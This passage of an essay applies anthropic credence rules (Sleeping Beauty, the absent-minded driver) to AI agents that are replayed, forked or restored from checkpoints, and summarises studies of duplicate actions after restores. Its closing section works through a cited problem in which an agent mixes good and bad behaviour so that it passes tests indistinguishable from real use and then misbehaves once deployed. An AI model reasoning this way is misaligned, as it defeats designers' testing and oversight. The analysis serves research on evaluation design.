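So Neal takes a credence of 0.40 as a sign that someone has left evidence out. That is a good reply for human beings, who always have plenty of details to include, but it doesn't work for an agent that has read a fixed prompt and produced one token, because its context contains nothing more to condition on.

Meacham, whose version of the rule has the same feature, has replied to the problem twice. His example has the same structure as the possible fork into an OAuth2 branch and a JWT branch. The sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads, in a black or white room chosen at random, and twice if it lands tails, once in each room. Whichever colour she sees, her credence in heads drops to 1/3. His 2008 paper extends this to strange worlds in which scientists create a brain for every experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience, some brain in the strange world matches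 it, so your credence in the strange world rises. He replied that this result depends on an artificial choice of strange worlds and troubles only people in outlandish situations, where intuitions are unreliable anyway.

Search programs routinely create this outlandish situation. Suppose a harness is equally likely to start one run, with an opening move picked at random from twenty, or twenty runs, one for each move. Under the existence rule, the agent's credence that the harness is trying all twenty is 1/2 before it sees its own opening and 20/21 afterwards, whichever opening it sees. Under the thirder rule, the credence is 20/21 from the beginning.

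Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, took the problem more seriously. He proposed a Learning Principle, which requires a person's present credences about the world to lie within the range of credences their rule might prescribe next. Dropping to 1/3 whatever the room's colour violates this principle. He then described a revised rule that satisfies the principle and treats a person's successors much as Schwarz's rule does. It gives 1/2 in the two-coloured rooms and for any number of random bits.

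Schwarz's rule has the same drawback as Lewis's. Under either rule, a sleeper who learns that her room is occupied however the coin lands must raise her credence in heads to 2/3, so Schwarz's rule is no use to an agent that may learn its attempt number. The Learning Principle also counts against the thirder, as Schwarz's similar argument did, but the thirder's credence changes when the number of runs may change, whereas under the existence rule an agent's credence changes when it reads a random bit that does not affect the number of runs.

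*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* also defends the rule by arguing that it need not lead to bad bets. Suppose every run can accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. After the agent reads one random bit, its credences are 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for tails with a second run that read the opposite bit, and 0.2 for tails with a second run that read the same bit. In the last case the other run is sure to make the same choice, so the agent should count the winnings twice. The expected gain is then −$1.20 + $0.80 + $0.80, or $0.40, and accepting is correct. The method gives the right decision for every bet of this kind, but the agent has to calculate the probability that another run matches it exactly before it can use its credence for anything.

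A commenter on the post suggested imagining people who are copied every day, and doubted that they would ever care which sources of randomness made their copies differ. Software agents are already copied routinely. Under the existence rule, a developer could shift an agent's credence about a coin by turning random sampling on or off, just as they could by printing a session ID.

### When a replay comes out the same

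Turning sampling off, which engineers call setting the temperature to 0, means the harness always chooses the most probable token. The same context should then always produce the same output, but in practice it often does not, for reasons that Joshi and colleagues explain in detail.

Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, and the order depends on how the work is divided. The difference is usually harmless. But suppose a model is continuing a recipe and gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change can make "butter" the more likely word, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

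A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, so the way it divides the work depends partly on other people's requests. Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batches as a main reason why users get different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. According to Joshi and colleagues, Atil and co-workers found that accuracy on the same set of tasks could vary by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0. Providers may also update a model without changing its name.

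Engineers can remove this variation by adding the numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch, and several systems now produce bit-for-bit identical outputs. These systems run more slowly and need the hardware and software to stay the same. Joshi and colleagues oppose making identical outputs the default because repeated samples can show rare dangerous outputs that a single fixed answer would hide. This is a good reason to test a model with many samples, but not an objection to exact replay for debugging and audits, where they agree it is valuable.

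A developer who wants to repeat an agent's run exactly has to keep the arithmetic, the random seed and the tool results the same. If a single token differs, the replay becomes a new sample. The recorded tool results may then no longer fit, because the agent may ask for a file that the first run never opened. Showing a saved transcript avoids these difficulties, but the model computes nothing, so there is no second run.

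Suppose a company audits one run in ten by replaying it once. Out of every 1,100 runs, 100 are replays, so by the thirder rule an agent should be 9% confident that it is in a replay. The other two rules give 5%. The agent's random tokens make no difference even under the existence rule, because the replay repeats them. An agent also can't test whether it is in a replay by choosing a random number, since it would choose the same number both times and have no record of the earlier choice.

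The rounding errors raise another problem for the existence rule. Two runs may produce the same tokens while the numbers inside the model differ in their last digits. The runs match exactly if only the text counts as evidence, but they probably don't if the internal numbers count too, in which case the agent's credence could depend on how busy the server was. The commenter on the blog post made a similar objection with a dot that Beauty sees in the exact centre of her view on Monday and very slightly to the right on Tuesday. It is hard to believe that her credence should depend on whether she can just notice the difference. The thirder rule avoids the problem because it counts two runs whether or not they match.

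### Whether an identical run counts twice

Counting two runs in either case assumes that an exact replay is a second run and not the first one again. Similarly, Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether there are two experiences or one when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

Bostrom's ethical argument imagines someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this implausible, and more so if the universe is infinite. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever anyone did, so Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause or prevent any pain.

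He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. If the true figure is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is evidence for that figure. Under Unification, identical experiences count once, so both readings occur equally often and a reading of 2.7 is no longer evidence.

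The red and blue runs show the same problem on a small scale. If identical runs count as one, the number of runs with the agent's evidence can only be 0 or 1, so the expected number equals the probability that there is at least one. The thirder rule is then the same as the existence rule. Bostrom's argument about evidence therefore also supports counting identical runs separately, although he does not accept the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty.

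Zuboff, who defends Unification, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons exchange small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, no single exchange would move you across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, and that it does not matter which brain we say has moved.

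To examine when one computation becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer built from copper wires and running a conscious program. We first picture a plane running along the inside of each wire, with no current crossing it. We then insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane, and finally pull the halves apart. According to Bostrom, one computation becomes two when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could get around a blockage in one half by crossing to the other. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs, even though both halves happen to receive the same ones.

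By this test, an exact replay is a second computation, since a developer could change a tool result in the replay without affecting the first run. When eight outputs are sampled from one prompt, a server may process the prompt once and reuse the result, in which case there is one computation up to the end of the prompt and eight after it. If a server returns a stored answer to a repeated request, it has done only one computation for two users. And if two chips work in step and combine their results after every small operation, they amount to one computation, like the parallel circuits that Bostrom considers, which rejoin before they can diverge.

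Bostrom also argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. He imagines a computer whose parts respond correctly only with a certain probability, but which by luck completes a program without an error. There is no plausible point between perfectly reliable parts and purely random ones at which the program suddenly stops counting as running. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually as the parts become less reliable, so a system could produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

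Whether a replay is a second run makes no difference to most engineering decisions. Ten replays use ten times the electricity of one on either view. A replay with recorded tool results also has no effect on the outside world, so the answer doesn't change what the agent should do about a customer's order. The answer matters if the runs might have good or bad experiences. If they do, a company that replays a distressing conversation a thousand times while debugging does a thousand times the harm under Duplication, and no additional harm under Unification. The answer also matters if someone scores the agent's forecast of whether it is in a replay, since a log with an entry for every run counts the original and the replay separately.

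### Remembered successes

Selection also affects what an agent can learn about itself. Neal gives the example of a telephone poll, which misses the opinions of people without telephones. An agent's memory can be just as one-sided if the harness saves only the successful attempt.

Suppose the harness allows up to five tries at a task, stops at the first success and saves only that attempt. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its tries will fail all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so it will remember a success on 83% of tasks. If it judged its ability by that share, it would greatly overestimate its chance of succeeding on the next try.

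Now suppose the agent does not know whether its success rate per try is 0.3 or 0.6, and considers them equally likely. It finds one saved success. If it ignores the selection, it compares 0.6 with 0.3 and gives the higher rate a credence of 0.67. But an agent with the higher rate would have a saved success 99% of the time, and an agent with the lower rate 83% of the time, so the correct credence is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.83), or 0.54. The saved success is weak evidence for the higher rate because an agent with the lower rate would usually have one too.

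The error grows with the number of memories. After ten tasks with ten saved successes, an agent that ignores the selection will be 99.9% confident of the higher rate, when it should be 85% confident.

A harness can avoid most of this by saving the number of tries along with the result.

| What the memory shows | Probability if the rate is 0.3 | Probability if the rate is 0.6 | Credence in 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
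| A success, number of tries unknown | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| A success on the first try | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A success on the third try | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Five failures | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A success on the third try lowers the agent's credence in the higher rate, because a more able agent would probably have succeeded sooner. A complete failure is the most informative result, but a harness that saves only successes leaves it out.

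If exactly one later run reads each memory, the three credence rules all give these figures, since the agent is uncertain only about its ability, not about which run it is in. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If every try starts with the same mistaken idea, five failures are weaker evidence about the agent's general ability than the table suggests.

The same distortion can arise within a single conversation. If the harness delivers the best of eight outputs on every turn, the agent's context contains only the selected outputs. When each output has a 0.3 chance of passing the tests, about 94% of the delivered answers will pass. An agent that took these answers as typical of its work would expect its next output to pass too, although the chance is still 0.3. The harness could correct this by stating in the instructions that each earlier answer was the best of eight.

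## Restoring an agent from an earlier checkpoint

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint returns its context to an earlier state but does not undo its later actions in the outside world, where it may already have spent money or sent messages. Discarding a resampled answer, by contrast, usually loses only some text.

In the school laptop purchase that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent reserves the budget before it saves the checkpoint. The table shows the purchase from that point on.

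| Event | What the agent's context shows afterwards | What has happened in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a checkpoint | Budget reserved | Budget reserved |
| The school approves one purchase | Budget reserved, approval given | Budget reserved, approval given |
| The agent authorizes payment to supplier R | Budget reserved, approval given, payment to R authorized | Budget reserved, approval given, payment to R authorized |
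| The agent restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L | Budget reserved | Budget reserved, approval given, payment to R authorized |

The context is the same in the first and last rows. The restore removed even the agent's decision to go back and consider supplier L. Unless something marks the restore, the agent cannot tell whether it is on its first pass (one run through the work after the checkpoint) or a later one. On a first pass it should ask the school for approval, but on a second it already has approval and has also authorized a payment.

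*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a restored system as a combination of the saved state, any components the checkpoint did not cover, and the outside world at the moment of the restore. These may never have existed together before. The saved text can also mislead the agent about its position. In 1,735 agent executions, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including "now" 222 times and "previous run" 44 times. A restored agent that reads the saved note "the discount is available now" will take "now" to mean the time of reading. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact time or version instead. An exact time would also let the agent compare the note with the clock and notice a gap.

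### The chance that the plan has already failed

Suppose the agent has a plan in its context when it saves the checkpoint, and the plan is sound with probability 0.7. If the plan is sound, it works on the first pass. If it is unsound, it fails, the supervising program restores the agent once without a marker, and the plan fails again. By the thirder rule, the agent's credence at the checkpoint that its plan is sound should be 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 2), or about 0.54, and its credence that this is the first pass should be 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Under the other two rules, its credence that the plan is sound stays at 0.7, because every pass starts from the same context.

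Suppose that a failed first pass leaves a visible trace with probability 0.8, such as a payment in the school's account. If the agent finds the trace, it knows that it is on the second pass and that its plan is unsound. The last two columns show what it should think if it looks and finds nothing.

| Rule | Sound, before looking | First pass, before looking | Sound, no trace found | First pass, no trace found |
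|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder rule | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Lewis's halfer rule | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Existence rule | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Out of 1,000 tasks, 700 have sound plans and take one pass each, and 300 have unsound plans and take two. The plan is sound in 700 of the 1,300 passes, or 54%. The agent finds a trace in 240 of the 300 second passes, which leaves 1,060 passes where it finds none. The plan is sound in 66% of those.

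Each of the three figures for "sound" after an empty search is the right answer to some question. The thirder's 0.66 is the share of sound plans among passes that look like this one. The agent needs this figure when deciding whether to rely on its plan. Whether 0.66 is high enough depends on how bad it would be to repeat a step.

The existence rule gives 0.70, the share of sound plans among tasks in which at least one pass finds no trace. The first pass of every task finds no trace, so the search doesn't change this figure. A company can use the figure to estimate how many of its tasks will succeed.

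Lewis's 0.80 is the probability that the plan was sound if an auditor picks a task at random, then picks one of its passes at random, and sees that this pass found no trace. An agent has little use for this number. It is also too high for any agent in this position, because an empty search could show at most that this is the first pass, and only 70% of first passes have a sound plan.

These figures assume that the plan is part of the checkpoint. If the agent instead makes a new plan on each pass, with an independent 0.7 chance of being sound, then 910 of the 1,300 passes have a sound plan, and the thirder rule gives 0.70. The other two rules give 0.81 because they give a task that succeeds on its first pass the same total weight as a task that takes two passes, the first of which always fails. An agent that plans twice from the same context will often make the same mistake twice, so the right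 figure before looking for traces is between 0.54 and 0.70.

An agent can easily overestimate its chance of finding a trace, because an action may take time to show. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. In some episodes a request timed out, and the agent had to work out whether it had gone through. When a lookup could show the result at once, leading models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56%. A restored agent has the same difficulty with anything that an erased pass started. If a trace would be visible by now with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the thirder's credence in "sound" after an empty search is 0.59.

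The user's words can also be evidence of which pass the agent is on. According to Anthropic, when a user restores a conversation in Claude Code, the old prompt returns to the input field for the user to resend or edit. A user who has just watched a pass go wrong may add a warning. Suppose users restore 30% of first passes, and warnings such as "don't touch the staging database" appear in 5% of first-pass prompts and 40% of second-pass prompts. By the thirder rule, an agent that reads such a warning should be 71% confident that it is on a second pass.

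### How a restore differs from Beauty's second waking

Sleeping Beauty only has to form a credence on Monday, but an agent's actions before a rollback can have effects that remain after its memory of them is erased. If Beauty had sold her car on Monday, she might wake on Tuesday with no memory of the sale and try to sell it again.

A restore, like a restart, usually follows a failure. An agent that knew which pass it was on would have credence 0.70 in its plan on the first pass and 0 on the second. Without a marker, it has credence 0.54 on both, which is somewhat too low for the first pass and far too high for the second. It may therefore retry a plan that it would drop if it knew it was on the second pass. This problem is worse for a restored agent than for a restarted one, because the restored agent finds the bad plan in its context, along with its own arguments for it, whereas a restarted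 agent would have to think of the plan again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters. It tested a system that lets a stuck agent choose an earlier checkpoint and return to it with notes on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, each with several linked requirements, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it kept going and 87.8% with the full system. Without the notes, it completed 51.2%, less than when it never went back. With the notes but without the files restored, it completed 43.9%, so a mismatch between the agent's context and its workspace was more harmful than a lack of notes.

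An inaccurate history can cause similar harm without a restore. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that had made a mistake earlier in a task. With an unedited history, they recovered in 50.1% of cases. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct action but left the mistake in the world, recovery fell to 43.7%. Leaving the mistake in the history and adding a truthful note beside it raised recovery to 65.8%, but writing that note requires the correct value, which a harness often doesn't have.

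Not every restore follows a failure. In the laptop example, the agent went back only to compare suppliers. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, restores the same checkpoint for every continuation it tests, so an agent in that benchmark learns nothing about its plan from the existence of other passes. A useful marker therefore gives the reason for the restore as well as the pass number.

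### What to expect when a rollback is possible

Suppose an agent knows that it is on its first pass and that a supervising program will restore it after each failure until a plan succeeds. It makes a new plan on each pass, and each plan has a 0.7 chance of success. The agent will not remember a failure in any later state, which raises the question of whether it should expect one.

The agent's credence that this pass will succeed should be 0.7, because 30% of first passes fail. On those passes the agent reads the error messages, even if no later state remembers them. Every final history contains a single pass that worked, so the agent could be certain of success if expecting something meant expecting to remember it. Similarly, a patient who knows that a sedative will erase their memory of an operation has no reason to think that the operation won't happen.

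The same mistake would make the agent underestimate its costs. If it spends $10 on paid data in each pass, its final history will show one $10 payment. But a task takes 1/0.7 passes on average, so the average bill is $14.29. A harness that keeps only successful passes creates the same one-sided record as one that saves only successful attempts. The agent should therefore budget for the passes it won't remember.

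An agent at the end of a failed pass that knows a restore is coming could expect nothing more, because its run is about to end and no later context will contain what it has just learned. Or it could expect to find itself back at the checkpoint, because the next run of the same agent will start there. Schwarz's account of Beauty, in which her Sunday state has two successors, fits the first answer better, because it makes the restored agent a successor of the agent at the checkpoint, not of the agent at the end of the failed pass.

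Either way, the agent should do the same things before the restore. It will lose whatever it has learned, and any record of half-finished steps, unless it saves them somewhere the restore doesn't reach. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to replace a cloud credential. The service creates the new credential, but the agent fails before recording it. After the restore, the agent requests another, and the first remains active but untracked. An agent that thinks it may be rolled back should record such steps as it takes them, and undo them where it can before asking for a restore.

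Some designers avoid the puzzle by letting the restored agent keep a lesson from before the rollback. The system prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) informs the agent that a rollback will return it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent has to give a concrete reason when it requests a rollback. It can then expect to continue from the checkpoint with what it wrote, much as a person wakes the next day with a diary.

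*The Artificial Self* argues that an AI cannot negotiate as a human can if someone can roll back its conversation, because pushing back gives the other side information to use against an earlier version of it. Suppose an agent that sells used laptops reveals late in a conversation that it would accept $300. If the buyer can return the conversation to its start, they can open with an offer of $300, and the agent will not know why they chose that number. At the start of every conversation, such an agent has to allow that the buyer may already have heard its answers.

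### What agents do after a restore

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when a restore removes a payment from an agent's context. They ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank designed to detect duplicate transfers by their reference numbers. The checkpoint came after the agent had verified the details of an action but before it acted. Duplicate transfers occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank's check failed because the restored agent made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as a new transfer. Ten trials with one model cannot establish how common such errors are, but any service that relies on the caller to repeat the same reference number has this weakness.

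An agent that can still see its earlier action may behave differently. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) used OpenAI's software for building agents to have an agent make a charge, then reopened the saved session with the charge still in its history. With each of two OpenAI models, the agent completed all 40 runs without charging again. This is what one would expect if the missing record caused the duplicates in the other experiment, but the two experiments used different models and software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

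Sometimes the framework repeats the action, whatever the model does. In another of Khan's experiments, LangGraph paused an agent so that a person could approve a tool call. After the person approved it, the harness returned to the pause and supplied a different decision. LangGraph reused the first decision and ran the tool again with the old value. This happened in all 80 runs, across two Claude models.

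An agent can't always tell from its own saved state that a step has run twice. Khan found that CrewAI, another agent framework, ran a completed step again after a restore, although according to its documentation a restore resumes "without re-running completed work". The framework's counter still ended at the correct value, because the restore had rebuilt the state from its initial values. Only a separate log of outside effects showed the duplicate. In the calculation above, the chance of finding a trace inside such a framework is zero, so the agent has to look outside it.

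Restored agents also do things differently the second time. Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 executions across five frameworks and reran the later steps three times. In 67.7% of executions, the new steps diverged from the original ones in a way that could affect the task's outcome. So an agent that may be on a second pass cannot assume that the erased pass did what it is now inclined to do. Lasting outside effects that the restored agent no longer knew about were much rarer, at 2.3%, but few of the tasks involved outside services.

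Even agents with their memories intact often repeat steps. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which a block of an agent's code had failed partway through, after some of its changes had probably taken effect. In 70.6% of 1,897 such cases, the agent issued the same changes again. After examining 200 cases more closely, they estimate that about a quarter of confirmed partial failures led to a harmful recovery. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted data or did something the task did not call for, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents could read the error and the failed code, which an agent restored to a checkpoint without a marker cannot do.

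### Records that the agent cannot edit

Something outside a restored agent has to keep the relevant facts, because the agent's context lacks them. In the laptop example, the execution record that Zheng and colleagues propose links the agent's second request for approval to the first, so the school doesn't have to approve the purchase again. The supervising program does not treat a payment to L as a repeat of the payment to R, because they are different actions. It still blocks the payment to L, because the school's rules allow payment to only one supplier.

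A restored call that reads "approve purchase 42" might reuse an existing approval or need a new one, and telling which requires the record's links as well as the call's wording. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorizations can require opposite decisions if their links differ.

Khan proves a related result about the frameworks themselves. Suppose a framework pauses for a decision, receives one, and then receives the same decision again. The second message could be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch, in which it should repeat the action. If nothing in the messages distinguishes these cases, no framework can handle both correctly. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Like the agent, the framework then cannot distinguish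 between two possible histories.

Deciding who should supply the mark is difficult. When Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to label its own operations, it gave repeated operations new labels. They also considered having the harness recognize repeats by their content. This would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the harness compared the calls. But identical calls can also be separate actions, and in 30 episodes the harness would have matched changes that the task required, such as adding the same product again after emptying a shopping cart.

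In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues propose using a second language model to compare each call made after a restore with a log of earlier ones. If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, the agent would get the recorded response. If its purpose is different, the system would block the call and require an explicit new branch. They did not implement the design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

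A record can also be wrong because a program may fail between acting and recording the action. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 tasks, including payments, messages and changes to resources, between these two steps. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the program acted first and in 93 when it recorded the action first. In the first arrangement, a restored agent may repeat an action that has already happened, and in the second it may skip an action that was never carried out.

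To find out whether an action happened before a crash, the program has to check with the outside service. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) combined a record, a fixed reference number that the service honours only once, and a check of the service after each crash. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, this system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler systems did so in 117 trials. When Xu turned off the check, there were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed an action, the program could not tell whether the action had happened. The full system processed operations at about a seventh of the rate of the simplest one. Li found that agents readily use such reference numbers if the service accepts them. When every simulated service did, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

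A record can protect the school even if the agent doesn't know about it. If the program silently returns the old approval, the agent may still think it is probably on its first pass and keep preparing a purchase that the program will block. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that stores notes about what happened after each checkpoint separately from the saved state, so that a restore doesn't erase them, and adds them to the agent's context. The system also reverses outside changes where it can, for instance by restoring the original rows of a database, which it saves before the agent alters them. With such notes, the laptop agent would read that the school has approved one purchase, that it has authorized payment to R, and that it went back to look at L. It could then compare the two suppliers knowing that it cannot simply pay the second.

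## From credences to actions when several runs share a decision

An agent without such notes still has to act, and any other run that reads the same context will probably act the same way. The value of an action then depends on how many runs take it, so the agent cannot decide what to do from its credences alone. The absent-minded driver is the standard example.

### The driver as a reset agent

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

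An agent that a harness resets between two identical decisions is in the same position. Suppose an agent decides when to release a program. The harness stops it at two review points, clears its context before each and asks both times whether to release now or continue testing. If the agent releases at the first point, customers get a faulty program (utility 0). If it continues once and then releases, they get a working program on time (4). If it continues twice, it misses the deadline (1).

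A fixed choice can't earn the 4, because the agent will choose the same thing at both points. Always releasing earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. The agent can do better by choosing at random each time. If it continues with probability p, it earns 4 with probability p(1 − p) and 1 with probability p², for an average of 4p − 3p². This average is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

An agent at a review point can ask whether it should stick to this policy. Every task reaches the first point and two thirds reach the second, so by the thirder rule the agent's credence that it is at the first is 3/5. Releasing is worth 4 at the second point and nothing at the first, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second point. At the first it is worth 2, because the next run will release with probability 1/3, which is worth 4, and otherwise continue, which is worth 1.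 The expected value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The agent has no reason to prefer either action, so it can keep choosing at random as planned.

The other two credence rules both assign 2/3 to being at the first point. With that credence, releasing seems to be worth 1.33 and continuing 1.67, so the agent would abandon the best policy.

The driver needs to be able to randomize. If he can only make a fixed choice, his best plan is to always continue. But at an exit he will think it equally likely that he is at the first or the second, so turning off is worth 2 on average and continuing only 1. He then wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing and his preferences are the same. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox, and a model that always picks its most probable token would face it too.

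### What a run's choice changes

The calculation at the review point treated the other run's behaviour as fixed, as in causal decision theory. There, an agent judges an action by its effects, and one run's choice does not cause another run to choose the same. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by the outcomes it should expect given that it takes that action. Two runs of the same model on the same text tend to choose alike, so a run that releases has strong evidence that the other run, if there is one, releases too.

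Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, use the causal approach and find no paradox in the example. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe the argument in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the driver at one exit determines only what he does there, and he can coordinate with himself only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein find this plausible but not compulsory, and ask what "mysterious psychic process" makes the driver believe that a change of mind is a single event, when he may soon face an identical exit.

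They also consider a driver who follows a program and can replace it at any exit, which changes his behaviour from then on. In the release example, this is an agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions. Suppose it has been following the best policy and has credence 3/5 that it is at the first review point. If it rewrites its instructions to continue with probability only 1/3, it expects 1.8 instead of 1.6. But the run at the first point reasons this way on every task, so the new instructions always apply from the start, and the agent earns only 1 on average. Designers who let an agent edit its instructions mid-task therefore risk losing a good policy, even if the agent calculates correctly.

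The evidential approach requires different credences. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post by Wei Dai with the same title as the paper, calculated that a driver who uses thirder credences and assumes he will choose the same way at both exits continues with probability 0.53. The commenter attributed this to the driver counting trips that reach both exits twice, although each trip has only one payoff. Under the existence rule, which counts each trip once, the evidential driver continues with probability 2/3. The table gives the policy that each combination leads to in the release example.

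| Credence rule | Decision theory | Probability of continuing | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder rule | Causal | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Thirder rule | Evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Existence rule | Causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Existence rule | Evidential | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The thirder rule weights a task by its number of runs. Evidential reasoning does too, because the agent assumes that its choice holds in all of them. An agent needs to apply this weight once, but it applies it twice if it combines the thirder rule with evidential reasoning, and not at all if it combines the existence rule with causal reasoning.

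### Stable policies that are not the best

The first combination also succeeds in problems other than the driver's. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when an agent follows the policy that is best in advance, a causal reasoner with thirder credences never expects to gain by departing from it in a single run. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that shows why. Suppose an agent raises the probability of one action by a tiny amount e in every run that reads a certain context. The probability that two runs both act differently as a result is on the order of e², which is negligible beside e. The change in the policy's value is therefore the sum of what single departures would achieve, with each position weighted by how often the agent reaches it, which is also how the thirder weights positions.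 No such change can improve the best policy, so the causal thirder expects no gain from departing alone.

Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample to the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions, that the driver's situations fall into separate groups whose members he cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who violates this assumption, because he would recognize the first exit but at the second does not know which exit he is at. A software agent meets the assumption if its context is its only evidence, because two contexts are either identical or different. The assumption could fail for a model that reads a context found only at the second review point but doesn't infer that it is at that point.

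The converse of the theorem is false, because a policy can be stable without being the best. Suppose a harness forks a session and each of the two runs chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. The company earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is stable, and always choosing B is too, because a run that expects the other to choose B would earn the company nothing by choosing A. A third stable policy is to choose A with probability 1/3, which gives both options an expected payoff of 2/3. The credences are beyond dispute here, since there are always two runs, but a causal reasoner may earn 2, 1 or an expected 2/3, depending on which stable policy it follows.

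An evidential reasoner who compares these policies picks A, because it expects the other run to do the same. But Tewolde and colleagues treat an evidential agent's choice as evidence only about runs with the same context. On their treatment, if the harness tells the runs "you are branch 1" and "you are branch 2", both choosing B is stable for the evidential reasoner too.

In general, the best policy is stable for an evidential reasoner with existence-rule credences, and every policy stable for that reasoner is also stable for the causal thirder. The evidential reasoner rejects some, but not all, of the bad policies that the causal thirder accepts.

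### How hard the best policy is to find

One remedy would be for designers to compute the best policy themselves and give it to the agent. With two review points this takes a line of algebra, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Tewolde and colleagues (2026) generated 61 problems to test how well computers solve them in practice: simulated tests of AI agents, searches in which an agent must forget the unsuitable candidates, and random decision trees. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished 28% of them within the time limit. It finished no simulation problem with more than about 100,000 positions and no other problem with more than about 20,000.

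Methods that need less compute look only for a policy that small changes cannot improve, which a causal thirder would find stable. The best of these methods came from a family called regret matching, in which the agent chooses actions in proportion to how much better it would have done with them so far. One regret matching method reached a stable policy on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent. In the main comparison, whenever Gurobi had established the best value, the methods that need less compute also reached it. This is not guaranteed, because Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which all of these methods settle on a policy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best.

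One of their small simulation problems shows how bad policies can be stable. An agent earns 10 in real use if it does what its designers don't want and 1 if it behaves well. Before each decision, the designers run a test with probability 4/5, up to a maximum of two tests. The tests look exactly like real use. The designers don't deploy an agent that misbehaves in a test, so it earns nothing. If the agent behaves well with probability g, it reaches real use with probability 0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g² and then earns 10 − 9g on average. The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. Always misbehaving earns 2, and it is also stable for a causal thirder. If all the other runs misbehave, a run that behaves well earns 1.8 on average, because a later run would probably misbehave in a test.

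Even if the agent found its best policy, these tests would deter it only about half the time. If the designers always ran two tests, the agent's best policy would be to behave well 74% of the time.

### Bets against Beauty

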